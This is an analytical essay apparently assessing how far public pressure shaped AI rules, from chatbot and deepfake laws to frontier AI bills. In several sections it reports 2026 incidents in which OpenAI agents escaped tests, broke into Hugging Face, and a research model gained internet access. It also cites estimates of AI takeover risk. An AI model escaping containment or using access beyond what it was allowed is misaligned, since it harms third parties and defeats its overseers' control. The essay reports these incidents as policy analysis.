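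SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. New York had already enacted a similar law that May. Both laws responded directly to the deaths, as the 1938 requirement to test drugs responded to the elixir deaths. The families got SB 243 quickly, but it addressed the specific danger better than the business model behind it. Legislators removed a ban on reward techniques that encourage compulsive use before passing the bill. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether.

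Bans on police use of facial recognition came from a longer campaign. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to adopt one, at the urging of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and local groups. The ACLU had shown the year before that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. The ACLU's Massachusetts branch began a campaign in June 2019, and several towns near Boston passed bans. Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban on 24 June 2020, a month after a police officer killed George Floyd and protests against racist policing spread across the country.

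The protests therefore can't explain the origin of the Boston ban, but they probably explain its timing and the unanimous vote. Amazon also suspended police use of its software that June, another case of a company acting before legislators did. Like the ban on undressing apps, the city bans disrupted little, since neither city's police relied on the technology. Some restrictions didn't last. Virginia heavily restricted local police use in 2021 and loosened the rules a year later, and New Orleans partly reversed its 2020 ban in 2022, when worry about crime had grown.

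Opponents of data centres have the most direct access to decision-makers, because the decision often belongs to a local council. In August 2025 the council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site for a huge data centre called Project Blue after residents packed public meetings to object to its use of water and power. That month St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, also after strong local opposition. Neither decision seems likely without the residents. But the developer in Arizona continued the project outside the city with a different design, so the vote moved the decision to another body.

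State rules have dealt more with who pays for the electricity supply. A 2025 Oregon law put data centres and other very large electricity users in a separate customer class so that households would not pay to supply them. Anger over bills helped, but consumer advocates and utility regulators worked out the remedy. In Scotland, the freeze on approvals followed the march in Edinburgh within weeks, which is about as close as any government has come to responding directly to an AI protest.

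### What senators heard

Congress held its best-known hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six of them, all called "Oversight of AI" and held by a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law. They produced about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted passages, mostly about three lines long, into themes and looked for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated.

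Three ideas stood out. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat. The second was that AI was inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the genie was "already out of the bottle". When asked to consider the experts who wanted a pause, Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause was going to happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush. The third was that American companies were defending American values against China, so strict rules would be harmful and foreign.

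Leach concludes that industry's framing made strong regulation look impossible or unpatriotic, and pushed present harms such as discrimination and energy use into the background. The evidence partly supports this, since senators and executives clearly shared these assumptions and no witness came from a protest group. But the timing weakens the claim that senators learned the assumptions from industry. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Senator Chris Coons contrasted Chinese and democratic AI at the same hearing, nearly a year before the executive whom Leach quotes most fully on the Chinese approach.

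The witness list was also less one-sided than Leach suggests. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix names 21 people and classes only eight simply as technology industry. Others were academics, media executives and critics who had left the companies. Senators did consider strong rules. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to have a licence, an idea Altman had endorsed in May. The proposal did not become law, perhaps more because of how Congress works than because of what its members believed.

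By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Blumenthal had treated such a slowdown as unrealistic three years earlier.

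It's too early to say how public pressure will affect these proposals. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped from tests, are a more plausible reason for them than marches of a few hundred people or an election in which few voters ranked AI as their top issue. Sponsoring a bill is also the easiest way for legislators to respond to public concern. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin for 18 months even if it passed.

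### Decisions made without a crowd

China regulated generative AI sooner than the EU did. Its internet regulator published draft measures on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Officials had a head start because they had adopted rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media a few days before ChatGPT came out. The government's main concern was control over information, and both the draft and the final version require content to reflect "core socialist values".

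The Chinese text changed in the direction companies wanted, without the need for public protest. The draft said that generated content must be true and accurate. The final measures call for providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, a standard that chatbot companies can meet. They also exempt systems that aren't offered to the public in China, and drop a requirement to retrain a model within three months to stop it repeating forbidden output. Chinese firms and academics had criticised the draft during the consultation, and economic ministries wanted the industry to grow.

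American officials imposed broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They wanted to slow China's military development, and few voters had heard of the chips. Nvidia, the company with the most to lose, designed weaker chips to stay under the limits, and officials tightened the limits a year later. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share of the revenue. The controls are a clear example of quiet politics, though security officials were involved as well as business.

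After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Protest groups had wanted governments to talk, but they were asking for binding limits, which a dialogue doesn't set. That summer's incidents may have helped bring about the agreement by giving the two sides something specific to discuss.

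On 20 September 2026, three days after a few dozen people from Stop the AI Race demonstrated in San Francisco, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The protesters wanted a pause that all companies would join and keep to, but OpenAI stopped alone, for less than two weeks, to fix its own containment. It said in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had stopped because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, with live internet access cut off and a central system able to halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Fear of regulators and bad press may have played some part in a shorter halt to some of its training, which OpenAI announced in August, when the earlier break-outs were already public, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*.

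### The verdicts

In the table, "strong" means that public pressure probably determined a rule's timing and shaped its content. "Partial" means that it clearly affected either timing or content, "weak" means that it did little more than help put the subject on the agenda, and "none" means that there is no good evidence of an effect. Pressure from companies doesn't count as public pressure.

| Rule or step | Attention beforehand | Effect on timing | Effect on content | Verdict |
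|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposed April 2021 | Mostly specialists | None visible | Little in the proposal | None |
| EU duties on general-purpose models, agreed December 2023 | ChatGPT's popularity | Little, as drafting began in 2022 | Stricter duties for the most capable models | Partial |
| EU ban on undressing apps, in force December 2026 | Grok scandal | Brought forward | Largely written around the scandal | Strong |
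| EU delay to high-risk duties, July 2026 | Very little | None | None; a public register survived through lobbying | None |
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Heavy, mostly among insiders | None | Did not save the bill | None |
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Left over from SB 1047 | Made inaction harder | Set mainly by experts and firms | Weak |
| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Moderate | May have discouraged a veto | Weakened after industry pressure | Weak |
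| US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Deepfakes of schoolgirls | Brought forward | Removal duty matched victims' demands | Strong |
| California and New York companion chatbot laws, 2025 | Teenagers' deaths and lawsuits | Brought forward | Suicide procedures, but few limits on design | Strong |
| City bans on police facial recognition, from 2019 | Civil liberties campaign, then the 2020 protests | Sped up in Boston | Outright bans | Strong |
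| Local refusals of data centres, from 2025 | Crowded public meetings | Immediate | Projects refused or halted | Strong |
| State rules on data centres' costs | Anger over bills | Some | Set mainly by regulators and advocates | Partial |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, pending December 2026 | AI incidents, small marches | Possibly brought forward | Too early to tell | Weak |
| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | None visible | Softened for industry | None |
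| US chip export controls, from October 2022 | Almost none | None | None | None |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | AI incidents | Possibly brought forward | No binding limits | Weak |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | AI incidents, tiny protests | Perhaps some in August | Aimed at the company's own failures | Weak |

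## Does governing the risks of AI depend on public pressure?

Public pressure has most influenced AI rules that protect people from harms that had already happened, such as fake nude images. There has been much less public pressure for rules on frontier AI, and people who want stricter rules there disagree about whether they need a mass movement to get them.

### Will firms and rival states hold back?

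Those who think public pressure is necessary start with the companies' incentives. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, stresses that OpenAI itself chose how to test the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July and which safeguards to leave off, and concludes that voluntary practices cannot replace enforceable rules. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that governments have to enforce safety practices across the industry because companies under competitive pressure don't seem to adopt them, even though most of the best practices are basic ideas that have been around from the start.

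The essay cites tentative estimates by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of the risk that AI takes control from humans. He puts it at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. These are one person's guesses about how much an agreement would reduce the risk, and they don't cover whether protest would produce one.

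Countries have a similar problem. On 30 September 2026, senators at a subcommittee hearing on the break-in disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

Scientists' attempts to restrain themselves can also alarm rivals. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused because they wanted the credit. When a few journals did withhold papers, Soviet physicists noticed the missing research, took it as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible, and pressed their government harder to act. Issues in Science and Technology uses this episode to argue that self-policing by experts is never enough.

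But oversight from outside a profession does not require public pressure. American judges began rejecting polygraph ("lie detector") evidence in the 1920s without any mass campaign. Public attention meanwhile helped the device spread, because reporters loved it and gave it its misleading nickname. By 1983 American employers were running more than a million polygraph tests a year.

Governments have also restricted AI companies without public pressure. The United States limited Nvidia's chip sales, and the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models over security concerns, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. So public pressure isn't necessary for every costly rule. But it is harder to see who besides the public would force all American developers to pause while officials think they are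 in a race.

### The case for insiders

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement would do more harm than good. In Leicht's view, nobody yet knows which rules will turn out to be useful, so the right demands keep changing, and a mass movement can't change its demands as fast as a small group of experts can. A movement built a few years ago around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but there is no comparable measure for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

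Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so because the public opposition looked genuine. If AI safety funders had organised it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured.

This example counts somewhat against the idea that insiders are enough, since the senators were responding to the public. Leicht opposes a single broad movement and prefers narrow groups that represent a real constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on child sexual abuse material. His advice fits the record of AI rules fairly well, since parents and victims achieved more than general campaigns did.

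Other writers fear partisan division most. *Preventing AI safety politicization* contrasts issues that a small circle of officials and experts handles quietly with issues that parties fight over, where policy changes suddenly and for ideological reasons. Gun control in the United States, for example, was mainly a matter of crime prevention until the late 1970s, when the National Rifle Association turned to politics. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* advises campaigners to avoid every political subject outside their mission, such as immigration or the Middle East, because each one reduces their credibility with people who don't already agree. The London march of 5 December would raise this concern because its supporters included Black Lives Matter UK, according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

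*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute that found negligible partisan differences among American voters on AI regulation. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by about ten to one. Politicians could still divide voters along party lines later.

The insiders' victories have been fragile. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU delayed parts of its law. Executive orders are easy to cancel, especially when few voters know they exist.

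### Waiting for the accident

A third group expects an accident to decide the matter. Social Change Lab, a protest research group, argues in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that events such as Chernobyl amplify existing movements more than they create new ones. If so, having organisations, allies and draft laws ready when an accident happens matters more than how many people march now.

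The Hugging Face break-in has been a partial test of this question. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July 2026, and by 24 July a Democrat and a Republican in Congress had a bill that would make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use (Stan 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, cited the incident as a reason to give more resources to the government's AI testing centre. Dozens of public interest groups wanted an investigation, and Senator Josh Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage, as makers of faulty products do. A non-profit sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for an injunction rather than money.

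*Even After an AI Cyberattack...* (Bolt, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient. The Senate hearing in September ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

The event clearly sped up proposals, but it did not lead to agreement on one of them. It is too soon to call it a failure, because Congress took about eight months to act after the elixir deaths of 1937 even though a bill had already been drafted, whereas in 2026 there were several competing proposals.

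The break-in also brought PauseAI fewer volunteers than a researcher's resignation did. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a British newspaper report, says that weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the break-in. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

### What Three Mile Island suggests

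In 2022, a summer research fellow at Stanford spent about 50 hours studying the Three Mile Island accident to learn how Americans might respond to an AI warning shot. The fellow was 95% confident that such an event can influence the public quickly and strongly. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear plants and 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were each at about 45%.

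The fellow was 90% confident that the response to an accident depends less on its size than on earlier discussion, news coverage and trust in those responsible. Several earlier American reactor accidents drew far less attention than Three Mile Island, although some killed people. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before Three Mile Island, and the evening news spent 40% of its airtime on the accident in the first week. The fellow was 85% confident that campaigners need a broader coalition to take advantage of a warning shot.

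The fellow also thought it 80% likely that the legislative response to a warning shot would be ineffective by default, especially when the technology is complicated. After Three Mile Island, the US government reorganised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the regulator failed to inspect some plants at all, and its staff often did not know enough to say what should change. The industry's informal self-regulation worked better because its staff understood the machines.

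The numbers are less precise than they look. The fellow says that they come more from prior beliefs than from the accident, which is only one case. That case was also chosen because the public responded, so it can show that a strong reaction is possible but not how often one happens. The 80% may also be too pessimistic, since the American drug law of 1938 followed a disaster and worked. The estimate is for what happens "by default", and the fellow advises having careful proposals ready beforehand, much as the drafters of the drug law did.

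### Pressure on the wrong risks

Other writers expect plenty of public pressure but doubt that it will address the most serious risks. Leicht predicts that a movement would draw its members from people worried about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, who would end up setting its demands. Politicians could then satisfy a general wish for regulation with rules that barely affect frontier models. Turnout figures for 2026 support his prediction, since by far the largest march was against data centres.

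Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite, that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants.

Public attention has not always matched the danger a technology poses. David Meyer's *How to Save the World*, a history of campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes a 2023 march on a weapons plant in Tennessee on the eve of the Hiroshima anniversary. The march seems to have drawn a couple of dozen people, although the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the nuclear threat, stood closer to midnight than it had in 1947.

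Calling these the "wrong" risks is a judgement about priorities that the families of teenagers who died after confiding in chatbots would not share. Misdirected pressure can also lead to useful rules, but only if someone in government has them ready. Senator Kefauver, for example, used alarm about birth defects to make companies prove that their drugs worked.

A mixed coalition is better at stopping a law than at writing one. Leicht makes this point in *The Flood* about the alliance that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws, which ranged from Democratic activists to the populist right and agreed on little else. This weakness mattered less for the anti-nuclear movement, which mostly wanted to stop plants that needed a licence. In the United States, developers don't need a licence to train a model, so campaigners for limits on frontier AI have to get a law passed.

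### Harrison's two studies

Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, wrote two studies in 2023 on whether such protests could work. Harrison's *Go Mobilize* examines whether protest could lead the United States to pause AI development on its own within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the European campaign against GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only about 10 hours on the literature he used to apply the lessons to AI.

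He chose GM crops because they resembled AI as it was then. In both cases, powerful companies were selling a supposedly revolutionary technology, and no disaster had shown that it could cause large-scale harm. Three of his reasons for optimism were that the public was already worried, that small protests had attracted a lot of press, and that the biotechnology lobby had probably outspent the AI lobby. American biotechnology firms spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and still lost in Europe. He found no anti-GM protest in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people. His main reason for pessimism, which he thought outweighed the rest, was that the campaign for a pause had no political party in power on its side, whereas GM protesters had one in several countries.

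Some of this is now out of date. One pro-industry political committee started in 2025 with more than $100 million, so the comparison of lobbies no longer favours campaigners. But members of Congress have now drafted a bill that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and AI has had incidents of its own. Harrison had suggested that a symbolic act, such as a strike by AI safety researchers, could set off a movement just as a disaster could, and Coxon's resignation was close to such an act.

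Studying a single success makes it hard to tell which of its features mattered. The United States had the same crops and a similar campaign, but the campaign failed, which suggests that supermarket concentration mattered. Harrison considers company campaigns, but treats them as reinforcing an existing trend towards stricter rules.

The second study, Harrison (2023), *Efficacy of AI Activism*, covers more cases in less depth, with two to four hours on each. He estimates how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each outcome:

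| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of protest's effect |
|---|---|
| Cancelling a Harvard experiment in reflecting sunlight | 30–60 points |
| Specific British emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 points |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 points |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out after 2011 | 10–30 points |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 points |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 points |
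| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 points |

For example, if the GM moratorium had a 90% chance of happening with the protests, his estimate means it had a 40–60% chance without them.

Harrison concludes that expert insiders and public movements help each other. In Kazakhstan, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. The test site closed two years later. A network of American and Soviet experts persuaded two US senators to set up a programme that helped newly independent Kazakhstan dismantle its weapons. In his other example, on CFCs, the British boycott of aerosols helped the experts who were pressing for a stricter treaty.

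These cases show that insiders and outsiders can work together, but not that insiders need outsiders. Harrison included a technology only if it had attracted protest, so he left out cases in which experts and officials managed largely alone, such as the British limit on embryo research. He was also looking for precedents of successful restraint, so we can learn little from his list about how often protest fails.

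In his history of nuclear weapons protest, Meyer finds that large movements usually arise when experts are divided and the losing side turns to the public for help. The movements won modest restraint, such as limits on testing and on some weapons, but nearly always asked for much more. On this account, the insider and outsider positions are partly stages of one dispute, because insiders become outsiders as they lose. Coxon's resignation also fits this pattern.

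### A model of the press as regulator

Some companies correct themselves after bad press, even when no law requires it. In 2024, Vox reported on OpenAI contract terms that stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI then dropped them. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this kind of pressure.

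The model has developers, users and two news outlets. Developers make either safe products, which cost more to make, or unsafe ones. Users can adopt every product, refuse every product, or follow an outlet's advice. The careful outlet investigates and is usually right, but it charges its readers. The careless outlet is free but no more accurate than a coin toss. Over time, users and developers copy the strategies with the highest payoffs, while the outlets' behavior stays fixed.

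In one of their simulations, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer gains 0.4 whenever somebody adopts its product, and pays 0.1 for safety. The careful outlet is right 90% of the time and costs its reader 0.05. The payoffs are then:

| User's strategy | User, if product is safe | User, if product is unsafe | Developer, if safe | Developer, if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
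| Adopt everything | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Follow the careless outlet | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Follow the careful outlet | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

For example, a reader of the careful outlet adopts a safe product nine times in ten, which is worth 0.36, and pays 0.05 for the advice.

Only users who follow the careful outlet give a developer a reason to be safe. A safe developer earns 0.22 more than an unsafe one from each of these users and 0.10 less from every other user, so safe developers earn more overall once about 31% of users follow the outlet.

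Whether users follow a careful news outlet depends on how many products developers make safe. If fewer than about 30% are safe, users do best to refuse them all. If more than about 88% are safe, users do best to trust them all and save the cost of the news. In between, the careful outlet is worth paying for. This produces cycles. When users follow careful news, developers make their products safe. Users then stop following the news, and developers are tempted to cut corners until it is worth paying for again.

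In the model, safe development fails when the careful outlet is too inaccurate, when its news costs more than about 0.35, or when safety costs more than about 0.25. It can also fail because of the population's starting mix of strategies. With a news cost of 0.1, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing. Simulated populations could leave that state if people occasionally tried a strategy at random.

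The model covers only harm to the person using the product, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge, which is a serious limitation for frontier AI. OpenAI's agents, for example, put Hugging Face at risk even though it was not the customer using them. If an unsafe product harms only people who don't use it, the user's loss in the table falls from 0.8 to zero, adopting everything becomes the user's best strategy, and no developer has a reason to pay for safety. The model leaves out users who would refuse a product out of conscience, as some shoppers did with CFC aerosols. Even so, it suggests that bad press can make chatbots safer for their users more easily than it can prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

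### Do the analogies hold?

Shoppers lost almost nothing by rejecting GM food, but rejecting AI would mean giving up tools that many people already use. By early 2026 the leading chatbots had about 1.5 billion active users a month, according to Computer Weekly's *AI enters its 'grassroots backlash' era*, and 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about their health. Harrison replies that a pause on training larger models would let people keep the ones they already use. He also cites a poll in which people who used AI more were more worried about it. The number of users therefore makes a ban on chatbots nearly unthinkable, but it is a weaker objection to limits on future models.

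No company in AI has quite the role that supermarkets had in Europe. Harrison doubts that a boycott could stop AI development, since developers were losing money in pursuit of later gains, AI has too many uses to avoid, and many models are free. Firms that buy AI in bulk come closest, but most of them want more of it.

Employees may have more leverage than customers. In 2018 Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the contract. Giving up one contract is a much smaller concession than giving up its main line of research.

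Governments also treat AI as strategic, much as France treated reactors. Harrison answers that protest has influenced policy on strategic technologies before, citing Sweden, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 1968. But Swedish leaders had come to think that the weapons would be expensive and might drag the country into a war, and Harrison puts protest's contribution at only 1 to 15 points. France is a more discouraging case, because it built its reactors despite mass protest and critical public opinion. A government that believes it is racing China is probably in a position more like France's in 1974 than Sweden's in 1968.

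The gravest AI risks have no visible victims yet, whereas campaigns for the deepfake and chatbot laws had victims who could testify. One of Harrison's cases shows that public pressure can work without victims. Harvard's experiment on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere had harmed nobody, but a letter from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, got a test flight put on hold within weeks. Reporters had a simple story about a small people and a rich American university. But a university gives way more easily than a company that has invested billions, and opponents had a specific test to oppose, with a date and a place.

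Data centres, like reactors, are built in a particular place and need local permits. Opponents of AI can contest those permits to delay projects and raise their cost, as anti-nuclear groups did. But delay hurt American reactors most because electricity demand was falling short of forecasts, whereas demand for data centres is growing. A company turned away by one council can also try another, since the computing doesn't have to happen near its users.
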